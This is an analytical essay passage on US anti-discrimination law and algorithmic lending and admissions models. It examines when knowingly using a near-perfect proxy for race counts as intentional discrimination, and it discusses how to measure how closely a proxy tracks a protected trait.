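# When knowing use of a near-perfect proxy counts as intentional discrimination in algorithmic decisions

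## Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

In United States discrimination law, a proxy is a variable that stands in for a protected trait, such as race or sex, without mentioning it. For example, a bank might use a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. It leaves race out of the model because the law forbids it to decide by race, but it includes the high school each applicant attended, which may correlate closely with race (Fagan, 2025, *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*). Where schools are heavily segregated, a guess at an applicant's race based on their school will seldom be wrong. If the bank turns down most applicants from a mainly Black school and they complain, it can truthfully answer that race is not a variable in its model.

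American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. *Disparate impact* is the unequal effect of a facially neutral practice, meaning one that does not mention the trait. Some statutes make such an effect unlawful unless the defendant can justify the practice and no less discriminatory one would serve. If the bank knew how reliably the school reveals race, and had other variables that predict repayment just as well and reveal much less about race, then it has at least arguably discriminated intentionally, even though its model looks at first like a case of disparate impact. Whether that argument succeeds matters because the two claims differ in what the claimant has to prove, what the defendant can say in reply, and which laws allow them.

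### What each claim requires

A claimant who alleges disparate treatment has to prove that the defendant had "a discriminatory intent or motive", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). This is easy to prove when the defendant has an openly discriminatory rule. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Few defendants now write such rules down, so most claimants rely on circumstantial evidence, such as who got the job, who was better qualified and what the manager said. The defendant usually answers by giving another reason, such as a thin credit history, and the claimant then tries to show that this reason is a pretext and not the real one. If the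 court believes the defendant, the claim fails, no matter how much the decision harmed one group.

The claim of disparate impact, which needs no proof of motive, goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a steam plant in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965, the year Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect and barred employment discrimination, the company let Black employees work only in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When it dropped that restriction, it began requiring a high school diploma of laborers who wanted to transfer. On the day Title VII took effect, it also added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any other department. In North Carolina in 1960, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men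 had finished high school. In a separate case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests.

The court of appeals found no racial purpose behind either requirement, and the Supreme Court did not disturb that finding. It still ruled for the workers because Duke Power could not show that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the requirement had continued to perform satisfactorily and earn promotions. The Court reasoned that Congress had directed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

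The diploma requirement in *Griggs* was a poor proxy for race. It would have excluded about two-thirds of the state's white men and seven-eighths of its Black men, so nobody could have told a worker's race from whether he had a diploma. The diploma was much more loosely connected to race than the high school in the bank example.

Later decisions turned the reasoning into a three-step procedure. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who defends the doctrine in a report for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, an advocacy group's research arm, describes how it runs in employment cases:

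1. The claimant shows with statistics that a particular practice causes worse results for a protected class. The comparison is with the people who were qualified and available, not with the population at large, and courts typically want a gap that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time.
2. The defendant has to prove that the practice serves a valid need. For an employer this means that the requirement relates to the job.
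3. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would serve the same need with less unequal effect.

The claimant would first show that the bank's use of the high school lowers the approval rate of Black applicants. The bank would reply that the school helps to predict default, and that avoiding default is a lender's purpose. The claimant would then have to produce a model that predicts default about as well without the school, or with less weight on it.

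Which side carries the burden of proof at the third step can decide the case. In *Inclusive Communities*, a Dallas nonprofit complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in Black inner-city areas and too few to projects in white suburbs. The trial court ruled for the nonprofit because the state agency had not proved that there was no less discriminatory way to allocate the credits. The court of appeals reversed because a 2013 federal housing regulation required the claimant to prove that an alternative existed. Either burden is hard to meet, since a defendant can hardly prove that no better model exists, nor can an outsider easily build one without the lender's data. Fagan would leave the burden on claimants, but only if they get data for testing.

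### Which laws allow which claim

All the federal laws that matter here forbid disparate treatment. They differ over disparate impact.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds state and local government, not private banks or employers, and it prohibits only purposeful discrimination. The leading case, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), arose under the Fifth Amendment, which puts a similar duty on the federal government. Applicants to the District of Columbia police force had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a written test of vocabulary and reading, and Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The court of appeals applied the approach of *Griggs* and ruled against the test. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a neutral law does not deny equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. It reasoned that the contrary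 rule would put in doubt a whole range of tax, welfare and licensing statutes that burden the poor more, and so burden the average Black person more than the more affluent white person.

Unequal effect can still be evidence of discriminatory purpose under the Constitution. A purpose is discriminatory if the decision-maker chose a course at least partly because it would harm a group. A court may infer that purpose from "the totality of the relevant facts", and some disparities are very difficult to explain on nonracial grounds. The Court in *Davis* did not infer it because the police department had made special efforts to recruit Black officers, 44 percent of its recent recruits were Black, and the test had a real connection to the training course.

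Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans only intentional discrimination in programs that receive federal money, but federal agencies long had regulations under it that also barred recipients from using criteria with discriminatory effects. Martha Sandoval relied on one of these, a Justice Department regulation, when she challenged Alabama's decision to give its driver's license examinations only in English, and she won in two lower courts. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that private people cannot sue to enforce the regulation, because it forbade conduct that the statute permits and only Congress can create a right to sue. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid.

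That left enforcement to the agencies, which could cut off funds. Three of them have since withdrawn their disparate-impact rules: the Justice Department in December 2025 (Bains), the Transportation Department in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

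Title VII allows both claims against employers. The impact claim has been written into the statute since 1991, so an agency cannot remove it, but the executive branch can still argue for a narrow reading. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on law, concluded that the federal guidelines on impact in employment are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office thinks the claim properly covers only practices reflecting "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". On that reading, an impact case would become an indirect way to prove disparate treatment, and much of the difference between the two would disappear. The opinion does not bind the courts, and it is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost although no court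 had found discriminatory intent.

The Fair Housing Act covers home sales, rentals and loans. *Inclusive Communities* settled, again by five votes to four, that the Act allows impact claims. The Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home "or otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. The Court relied on the quoted phrase, which refers to the result of an action rather than the reason for it. It also said that a statistical gap is not enough without a policy that causes it, and that courts should strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

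The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending in general. Under a rule in effect since July 21, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reads the Act as allowing no disparate impact claims. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thinks it unclear whether courts will agree. A family whom a bank's model turns down for a mortgage can bring an impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but if the same model turns them down for a car loan, federal law may offer them only a claim of intentional discrimination. State law may offer more, and the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states say they will go on enforcing it.

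### Why leaving out race does not remove it

A predictive model estimates something unknown, the target, from things already known, the features. For the bank, the target is whether an applicant will repay, and the features include income, debts and high school. The bank trains the model on records of past borrowers whose repayment it knows. Training gives each feature a weight, compares the resulting estimates with what those borrowers did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, repeating this until the errors stop shrinking by much. The bank then applies the final weights to new applicants. A feature gains weight if it helps predict repayment, even when it helps because it carries information about a trait missing from the data.

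Some invented figures show how much can come back this way. Suppose that all the bank's past borrowers were Black or white, that 90 percent of the white borrowers and 80 percent of the Black borrowers repaid, and that within each group the school made no difference whatever. A model with race in it would estimate 90 and 80. Now take race out and leave the school in. There are two schools of equal size, one 95 percent Black and the other 95 percent white. The best estimate for a graduate of the mainly Black school is

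0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 90 = 80.5 percent,

and for a graduate of the mainly white school it is

0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 90 = 89.5 percent.

Nine of the ten points of the racial gap have returned through a variable that does not itself affect repayment. If each school had been only 70 percent one group, the estimates would have been 83 and 87, and four points would have returned. Deleting race narrows the gap less when school predicts race more accurately.

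Fagan runs the exercise in the other direction, using marital status, another trait on which lenders may not base a refusal. His imaginary bank predicts default from two features, a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts, and each accounts for half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all of the variation and the two original features explain none, so they had predicted default only as proxies for divorce. Taken literally, the example would not work in an ordinary regression. If the two features together predict default perfectly, and marital status does too, then the features reproduce marital status exactly and the regression cannot separate their effects. The example works as he intends if the fit is slightly looser.

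Real features are seldom purely proxies or purely predictors. Income predicts repayment because people repay their loans out of it, but it also correlates with race. Credit scores correlate with race too, and Fagan cites averages of 734 among white people and 677 among Black people. A lender that excluded every feature correlated with race would have little left to base its decisions on, so correlation alone cannot make a feature unlawful.

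This can happen without anyone at the bank wanting it to. Bains centers his case for keeping disparate impact on that point. He argues that most AI systems are not built to discriminate and that outsiders often cannot see into them, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination will miss most of the harm. He is probably right about the typical system. A claim of disparate treatment has a chance against the less typical bank, which knows what its high school variable does and keeps it without needing it.

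### What turns on the classification

If the bank's use of the high school counts only as disparate impact, the bank can defend it by showing that the school helps to predict default, and it wins unless the claimant offers a less discriminatory model that serves the same purpose. If it counts as disparate treatment, the bank loses that defense, just as a bank that put race itself into its model could not avoid liability by proving that race predicts default. Title VII does let an employer rely openly on sex, religion or national origin in the rare job where the trait is a genuine qualification, but it makes no such exception for race. A government body that classifies people by race faces the strictest scrutiny, and *Davis* repeats the rule that only "the weightiest of considerations" can justify it.

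The classification can also decide whether there is a case at all. The applicant from the mainly Black school must persuade the court that the lender used the school because of race if the lender is a state agency sued under the Equal Protection Clause, if it receives federal money and is sued under Title VI, or if the loan is for a car and the court accepts the Bureau's new reading of the credit statute. In these suits, the applicant can use the statistics only as evidence of intent. Showing that the school variable hurts Black applicants, or even that the lender could have managed without it, is not enough.

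## The argument for intentional discrimination from a needless close proxy

An applicant who has to prove intent could try to prove it from the bank's choice of variable, and Fagan supplies an argument for doing so. It takes up only a few paragraphs of his article. His main proposal is a comparative test that ignores motive: of two equally accurate models, the decision-maker should use the one with less proxy power, his term for how much of a model's output race indirectly explains. He thinks that banning proxies outright would usually make little sense, but he sees a limited case for a ban when the proxy is perfect or nearly so. That case runs roughly as follows:

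1. The variable is a near-perfect proxy for race, at least among some of the applicants.
2. The decision-maker knows this.
3. Other variables, less closely related to race, would serve the same lawful goal.
4. The goal therefore gives no reason to use the near-perfect proxy, and its only effect is to screen applicants by race.
5. A decision-maker who uses it anyway discriminates intentionally.

Fagan's own conclusion is shorter: "Knowing use of a superfluous proxy amounts to discrimination."

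Fagan calls this argument a suggestion, and it is not settled doctrine. He writes that case law will "perhaps" evolve to disfavor such variables. His footnotes list near-perfect proxies that courts have let stand. One is an airline's ban on cornrows, which a Black employee challenged unsuccessfully in 1981. Another is the preference for veterans in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld although at least 98 percent of the veterans were men.

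### The high school and the accent

Fagan's main example is a college that wants to admit the students who will do best academically, which is a lawful goal. Its algorithm uses SAT scores, high school grades, advanced classes, awards and the high school each applicant attended, all of which correlate with race. For 20 percent of applicants in the example, the high school is a perfect or near-perfect proxy for race, because nearly everyone at their school was of one race. To show that this is realistic, Fagan cites a Government Accountability Office finding that 14 percent of American schoolchildren attend schools almost exclusively of one race or ethnicity. When the algorithm gives weight to the school of one of these applicants, it indirectly gives weight to race.

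He does not claim that this proves intent. He thinks intent becomes more plausible once the college learns how much the school reveals and keeps using it, and even more so if the algorithm relies heavily on the school and gives little weight to scores and grades. In his example, he expects the school to explain little about academic promise because scores and grades measure it more directly. He thinks even a small weight on the school could be unlawful. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from counting race as a plus or a minus, and a college that knows the school is a proxy for race may be doing that.

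For the other 80 percent, the school is a poor predictor of race, and using it is less of a problem. The college could therefore consider two algorithms, one that uses the school for these applicants and one that omits it for the rest. Fagan thinks this would probably be disparate treatment too. An applicant's school would determine which algorithm the college used, and at a segregated school that comes close to letting race determine it.

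Fagan then supposes that fewer applicants attended segregated schools, only 100 out of 40,000 (0.25 percent). The college believes that knowing which school applicants attended helps it make better decisions about everyone else, and that a second algorithm would cost too much. Fagan still expects the law to forbid the variable if it has some effect on admissions and the college knows what it reveals. Places are limited, so whenever one of the 100 gains or loses a place because of their school, someone else in the pool loses or gains one.

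In another example, a university routinely rejects applicants who speak English with a foreign accent, and accent matches national origin 95 percent of the time. The reverse does not hold, since many people born abroad have no such accent. Fagan thinks the rejected applicants could argue discriminatory intent just as well as disparate impact, because a strong relationship is easy to notice and the university probably noticed it. The case for intent is stronger if someone pointed out the relationship and the university continued the practice. He does not discuss what the university could have used instead of accent, so the example rests only on how closely accent tracks national origin and on the university's knowledge of that relationship.

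### Inferring knowledge or ignoring intent

Fagan states two different rules without separating them. In one footnote he writes that near-perfect proxies can count as perfect ones insofar as "nearness gives rise to an inference of knowing discrimination". Here closeness is evidence about a state of mind. A court would look at the statistics and then ask whether the college had noticed how closely school tracks race. The college could answer that it never compared the two, and the applicant could produce an email, a consultant's report or an earlier complaint to show that it knew. If the court found that the college knew, it would still have to decide whether the college used the school because of race or merely in spite of the effect, which is the line the Supreme Court drew in *Feeney*. If the weaker proxies would have served just as well, the college would have trouble naming any reason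 other than race for using the school.

In another footnote, Fagan writes that with a near-perfect proxy "intentions do not matter" and that using one "triggers strict liability". Strict liability, a rule in parts of tort law, holds people responsible for a harm whatever their state of mind. He attaches the footnote to a comparison from moral philosophy. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that 100 civilians will die, may be less blameworthy than one who sets out to kill 100 civilians. Fagan's lawmaker, who wants to maximize social welfare, asks only whether there was a less harmful way to destroy the factory. If precision-guided missiles would destroy it and kill 50 civilians, the army should use them.

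A court that applied strict liability would not need evidence of what anyone knew or wanted, but it would need a threshold for how close a proxy has to be, and for how many of the applicants. It would not have to ask about alternatives. A college may not use race even if race helps to predict grades, so if the high school counts as race, the college may not use the high school either, however useful it is. Strict liability goes well beyond the present law of disparate treatment, which requires intent. Fagan also does not hold to it consistently. In the same footnote he equates disparate treatment with "knowing and intentional" use of the proxy, and a little later he allows that perfect proxies for sex and age may be lawful where a business needs them and has no alternative.

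Fagan's conclusion about the 100 applicants holds only if the college's purpose is irrelevant. By assumption, the college thinks that considering the school improves its decisions about the other 39,900. The variable is therefore not superfluous, and a court has no ground for concluding by elimination that the college wanted to screen by race. In the main example, a court can reach Fagan's result by inferring purpose from the circumstances. Courts already do this, so they could accept his result more easily in that example.

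### Whether a needless variable only screens by race

Even as an inference, the argument needs more than closeness and knowledge. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, the computer scientist Tschantz (2022) distinguishes several meanings of "proxy discrimination". A variable may have the *capacity* to reveal a trait, a model may *use* the variable, and that use may be *capacity-induced*, meaning that the model uses the variable because it reveals the trait. In the college example, the schools' segregation shows capacity, and the weight the algorithm gives to the school shows use. Fagan's process of elimination still has to establish that the college uses the school because it reveals race.

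A stated reason for using a proxy is not a pretext just because other variables would serve the same purpose. A college can truthfully say that an applicant's high school predicts success, even if grades and scores predict it equally well without the school.

Suppose the college retrains its algorithm without the school as an input and admits exactly the same people. Then no applicant lost a place because of the school. Fagan accepts this, writing that a proxy that adds no explanatory power has no indirect discriminatory effect. He expects employers to drop such variables themselves to save the cost of collecting the data. Yet his short conclusion would seem to condemn a college that kept one, even though nobody would have been harmed.

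The outcome is different if accuracy stays the same while the people selected change. Fagan gives an example of this too, though he uses it for his comparative test. An employer wants to hire 100 people and ranks applicants by the profit it expects each to bring in. It would hire 60 men and 40 women if its model included undergraduate major, which correlates with sex, and 50 of each if the model left major out. The expected profit is $20 million either way, so including major shifts ten jobs from women to men without increasing the employer's expected profit.

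This can easily happen when there are more suitable people than places. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, imagine ten people, six of them qualified, competing for five places. Two equally good models each select four qualified people and one unqualified person, but not the same five. There are 15 ways to choose four people from six and four ways to choose one from four, which gives 60 equally accurate selections. If we add race to their example, so that three of the six qualified people and two of the four unqualified people are Black, then six of the 60 selections include one Black person, 24 include two, 24 include three and six include four. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one selection over another.

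Real data can behave in a similar way. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that trained many models on small samples of several datasets and tested them on the full data. In many cases the gap between groups' selection rates varied considerably more from model to model than accuracy did. The paper warns that results may differ in industry, where companies train on much more data.

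An employer in this position has harmed people for no gain, but not necessarily on purpose. Any selection it makes will have some mix of races and sexes, and if it trained only one model, it never chose the 60 men over the 50. To infer purpose, a court would have to know that the employer had seen both models, or at least knew the second was available. Fagan's argument includes knowledge that the proxy reveals the trait, but it should also include knowledge that a weaker proxy would suffice. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) makes the same observation about equally accurate models but draws a different legal conclusion from Fagan's. It describes the typical harm from algorithms as unintentional but avoidable, and discusses it under disparate impact.

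### When no weaker variable will do

If removing the proxy makes the model worse, the argument fails at an earlier premise, that other variables would serve the same goal. Sharma (2026) writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders typically remove a variable when they identify it as a proxy, and that their models then predict less well. One of Sharma's tests used California census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Removing education lowered the model's score from 0.896 to 0.887 on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that the model ranks a random person above that income higher than a random person below it.

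This is weak evidence against Fagan. Education was a very loose proxy in these data. Sharma's test flagged it because about 29 percent of people without a high school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race alone", compared with about 12 percent of everyone. Sharma also works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the research and has patents pending on a method that alters proxies instead of removing them. In the census test, one version of that method lowered the 29 percent figure to about 16 percent and kept roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added. If such methods work more widely, a lender that says it needed a proxy may still have been able to use a less revealing version of it.

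Proxies that are useful only because they reveal race pose a more serious difficulty. In the earlier example of the bank and the two segregated schools, the school is such a proxy. Without it, the bank would estimate a repayment rate of 85 percent for everybody, which is too low for the white borrowers and too high for the Black ones. If the bank has nothing else that separates the two groups, the school improves its predictions entirely by revealing race.

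Fagan's process of elimination does not apply to this bank, because the school is not superfluous. His own example of divorce has the same problem. He supposes that a statistician finds another variable, military service, which is unrelated to marital status and predicts default equally well. In a footnote he concedes that this is "probably unlikely", because a variable that predicted default so well would probably correlate with marital status too. The argument is therefore better suited to a lender that dislikes Black borrowers than to one that merely profits from guessing who is Black, while strict liability would cover both.

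### Innocent reasons for keeping a needless proxy

Even if a weaker proxy would have been enough and using the close one did make people lose places, there may be an ordinary explanation, which is that the training process put the close proxy in the model. Tschantz's example is ridge regression, which tends to give some weight to every permitted feature that correlates with the target. Such a model will use the high school even if it doesn't need to. It may do so because of the school's link with race, although no person wanted that.

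*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much lenders know. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders check their models for discrimination. Lenders review individual variables for close correlation with a protected trait, and one regulator said that institutions often keep red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not go into a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear connection with credit. If a bank put the high school on its yellow list, read the analysis and used the variable anyway, it could hardly deny knowing about the correlation.

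But the people who know about the proxy may not be the people who build the model. Many lenders withhold data on race from their modelers, so that nobody can put race into a model, and have a separate team do the testing. One engineer said that modelers were told to change a model but couldn't see the analysis of its effects, so they didn't know what to change. A modeler could therefore keep the school as an input without knowing it was a proxy for race, while a colleague had a report on it. A court would then have to decide whether to treat the bank as knowing what either employee knew.

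Many lenders also test whether they need a variable. Most of the people interviewed said that when a model shows a disparate impact, they mainly use "drop-one" analysis, removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. If the model is still about as accurate without the high school, the lender has its own evidence that the school is superfluous. But the test can mislead. If zip code and high school carry nearly the same information, each will look superfluous because the model still has the other, even though dropping both might make the model much worse. A lender that never tried dropping the school, or that kept it because its existing methods seemed good enough, may not have known that it had an alternative.

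Cost is a harder excuse to judge. Black and colleagues heard that executives may reject a less discriminatory model as not worth the expense, and that company policy allows them to. Some lenders accept a 1 or 2 percent loss in performance for a fairer model, while others accept practically none. One participant knew modelers who would argue over a difference of 0.000001. Another said that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5 percent before they retrain it. If a bank routinely tolerates that much decline but rejects a model that omits the high school because of a smaller loss, a court has some reason to doubt that the bank kept the high school for the sake of accuracy.

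## How closely a variable stands in for a protected class

Fagan's argument starts from a near-perfect proxy, but he gives no single measure of how closely a proxy matches a protected class. In one example, accent matches national origin 95 percent of the time. In another, the high school attended reveals race for 20 percent of applicants. Figures like these can describe very different variables, as two invented cases show.

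Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 300 of them in a protected group B. A yes-or-no variable X, such as having attended one of certain schools, is true of 285 members of B and 15 other applicants.

| | In B | Not in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X true | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| X false | 15 | 685 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the applicants with X, 95 percent are in B, and 95 percent of the applicants in B have X. Someone who guessed each applicant's group from X would be wrong about 30 people in 1,000.

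Now suppose a state employer has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and 147 of the men and 3 of the women are veterans.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 147 | 3 | 150 |
| Not a veteran | 353 | 497 | 850 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Here 98 percent of the veterans are men, so by the measure just used, veteran status is an even better proxy than X. But most men are not veterans, so someone who guessed that every veteran was a man and everyone else a woman would be wrong about 356 people in 1,000, compared with about 500 for a coin toss.

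The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, reflects this difference. It runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match (or −1 for a perfect mismatch). For X it is

(285 × 685 − 15 × 15) / √(300 × 700 × 300 × 700) = 0.93,

and for veteran status it is

(147 × 497 − 3 × 353) / √(150 × 850 × 500 × 500) = 0.40.

Even if all 150 veterans were men, phi would rise only to 0.42, because men far outnumber veterans. An attribute can therefore be only modestly correlated with a trait even if everyone who has the attribute also has the trait.

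The relevant figure from the table depends on whom the rule harms. If the employer refused to hire veterans, 98 percent of the people it excluded would be men, although 71 percent of men would be unaffected. If it preferred veterans, as Massachusetts did in *Feeney*, it would pass over the other 850 applicants, who are 58 percent women and 42 percent men. A woman suing over the preference could also point out that 99.4 percent of the women are not veterans, so it helps almost none of them.

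Fagan calls relationships like the one between accent and national origin asymmetric, and he would treat them as near-perfect if the proxy predicts the trait. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, also require the trait to predict the proxy before they call a proxy perfect. Tschantz illustrates the consequence with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. Someone's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal their locker number. By the two-way definition, the locker room is a proxy for sex and the locker number is not, even though the number reveals the room. This definition seems too strict for discrimination law, because an employer who wanted to exclude women could do so just as effectively with a list of locker numbers.

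### Rare values and changing populations

A correlation averages over everyone, so it can be low even when one value of a variable strongly indicates membership in a protected class. In one of Sharma's simulations, a fifth of the population belonged to a group and 1 percent of people had a certain value. When the link between the value and the group was strongest, 92 percent of the people with that value belonged to the group, but the correlation was 0.19. In another simulation, members of the group were concentrated in one band of a numerical variable. They made up as much as 91 percent of the people in that band, while the correlation was 0.02.

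Sharma therefore judges a variable by its most revealing value. In a widely used dataset on American adults' incomes, this test identifies "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. Mutual information, a common measure of how much one variable reveals about another, worked less well. It scored the United States higher than China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for Asian or Pacific Islander race. An average could make Fagan's high school variable look harmless, because the variable reveals race for only a fifth of the applicants.

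A fixed percentage is also a much harder standard to meet for small groups than for large ones. If a group makes up half the population, a value has to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it before 95 percent of the people with that value are members. For a group that makes up 3 percent, the value has to be about 614 times as common, and for one that makes up 80 percent, only 4.75 times. Sharma proposes fixing this ratio, called the Bayes factor, and letting the percentage vary. In the invented tables the ratio is 44 for X and 49 for veteran status, so veteran status is a slightly stronger proxy by this measure, although its phi is less than half as large. This comparison applies only to what being a veteran reveals about group membership, and not being a veteran reveals little.

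The share of people with X who belong to B also depends on the population. If only 30 of the bank's 1,000 applicants belonged to B, and X remained as common as before both in B and outside it, about 28 members of B and 21 other people would have X. The share would fall from 95 to 58 percent. The same variable could therefore be a near-perfect proxy at one branch of a bank but not at another. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. For a claim against a particular bank, the sensible population is the people it made decisions about, but there is no single population to use for a vendor that sells one model to many banks.

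Sharma lets each organization choose the required ratio, which makes the test flexible but gives courts no threshold for near-perfection. The simulations used a ratio of 19, and the census test of education described earlier used 3. For the racial category that the census test flagged, a ratio of 3 requires 28 percent of the people with a given value to be members, and a ratio of 19 would require 72 percent. Neither percentage is near-perfect in Fagan's sense. Judging a variable by its most revealing value also produces false alarms. Some zip codes with few applicants will contain only one race by chance, so Sharma recommends allowing for small samples and for the number of values tested.

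### What makes a variable a proxy

A close correlation with a protected class may not be enough to make a variable a meaningful proxy for it. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, used to predict who will develop sickle cell anemia. The result correlates with race, but it predicts the disease because the test detects the allele. He thinks it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

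In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Hellman (2025) sorts existing accounts of proxies by whether they rely on statistics, the history that explains a correlation, or the decision-maker's intentions. She compares them using two cases. In *Facebook Group*, the law forbids a life insurer from using genetic information, and the insurer's algorithm instead uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In *Unintentional Redlining*, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses zip code to predict repayment, and disproportionately rejects Black and Latino borrowers.

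Her example of a statistical account is Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They hold that a neutral practice amounts to proxy discrimination if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from its unequal effect on a protected class. In their version of the Facebook example, the group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Among customers with the same genetic risk, membership would probably no longer predict insurance claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. Among customers of the same race, membership would probably predict claims as well as before, so it is not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices would fall disproportionately on Black customers.

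Hellman takes the test to require that the variable predict the target *only* through the protected trait. She objects that zip code would then not be a proxy for race in *Unintentional Redlining*. Zip code also tracks wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment among people of the same race. Her objection has less force against the words "at least in part", which allow a proxy to get only some of its predictive power from the trait. For example, if comparing people of the same race removed a third of zip code's predictive power, that third would have come from race.

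This test depends little on how closely a variable matches the protected class. In the earlier example of the bank and the two schools, school made no difference to repayment among people of the same race. It was therefore a proxy for race whether each school was 95 percent one group or only 70 percent, even though at 70 percent its correlation with race was just 0.40, the same as the correlation between veteran status and sex. X could also match group B almost perfectly and still fail the test if it predicted repayment for a reason unrelated to group membership.

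The test is also hardest to apply to the closest proxies. To find out whether X matters among members of B, the bank must compare the 285 members who have it with the 15 who do not. If about 80 percent of those 15 repaid, the margin of error on that rate is about 20 percentage points either way, so the bank could easily miss a difference of ten points. A lender with a million similar applicants would have 15,000 such exceptions and could measure the difference well. A perfect proxy has no exceptions, so the lender cannot make the comparison however much data it has.

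Hellman once proposed, and then criticized, a historical account on which a variable is a proxy for a trait if past discrimination or injustice explains their correlation. Zip code qualifies because of how American neighborhoods became segregated. The Facebook group probably doesn't, because people with a genetic disease would want to share their experiences even in a society that had never mistreated them. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson goes further and requires no present correlation, so on her account it doesn't matter how closely the variable tracks the trait.

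Under the intentional account that Hellman finds in American constitutional law, a variable becomes a proxy only if someone chooses it to pick out people with the trait. Neither of her two cases qualifies. Almost no variable in machine learning would qualify, because a training process has no intentions and the people who run it seldom design it to find stand-ins for race.

Hellman concludes that all of these are reasonable descriptions of how people use the word, and that examples alone cannot show which is right. She thinks it is more useful to ask when the law should treat a proxy as if it were the protected trait. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. If discriminating means acting for a certain reason, only deliberate proxies count, but if it is enough that a trait causes the decision, unintended ones can count too. Hellman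 prefers the causal view, and she believes the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. In her view, then, the law should treat a near-perfect proxy as the protected trait only if using it carries a similarly demeaning message.

Fagan starts from the descriptive premise that the high school almost perfectly predicts race and concludes that the college is discriminating by race. That conclusion is a judgment about how the law should treat the college's conduct, which the statistics alone don't support. His argument therefore also depends on what the college knew and on the weaker variables it could have used.

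### Whether the model uses the proxy

A bank may hold data that identify race perfectly but never use them. Datta and colleagues therefore define *proxy use* as occurring when a part of the model's calculation is associated with the protected trait and also influences the output. They measure influence by taking two people at random, giving one of them the other's value for that part alone, and checking how often the decision changes. If the bank refused everyone with X and accepted everyone else, the decision would change whenever the two people differed on X, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent. If the bank used X only to break ties, in a random one percent of cases, the figure would be 0.42 percent, even though X would predict membership in group B equally well.

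A model can use a proxy for a protected class even when its results are equal across groups. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a policing model that gives people of one race higher risk scores. Someone tries to fix this by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some people of that race until the average is the same for every race. The proxy is still in the model, and it still harms the people of that race whose scores were not lowered.

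Their paper adapts the definition to linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ.

A *component* P of the model is any sum that keeps between none and all of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

For a protected trait Z, the two conditions become

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z)),

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

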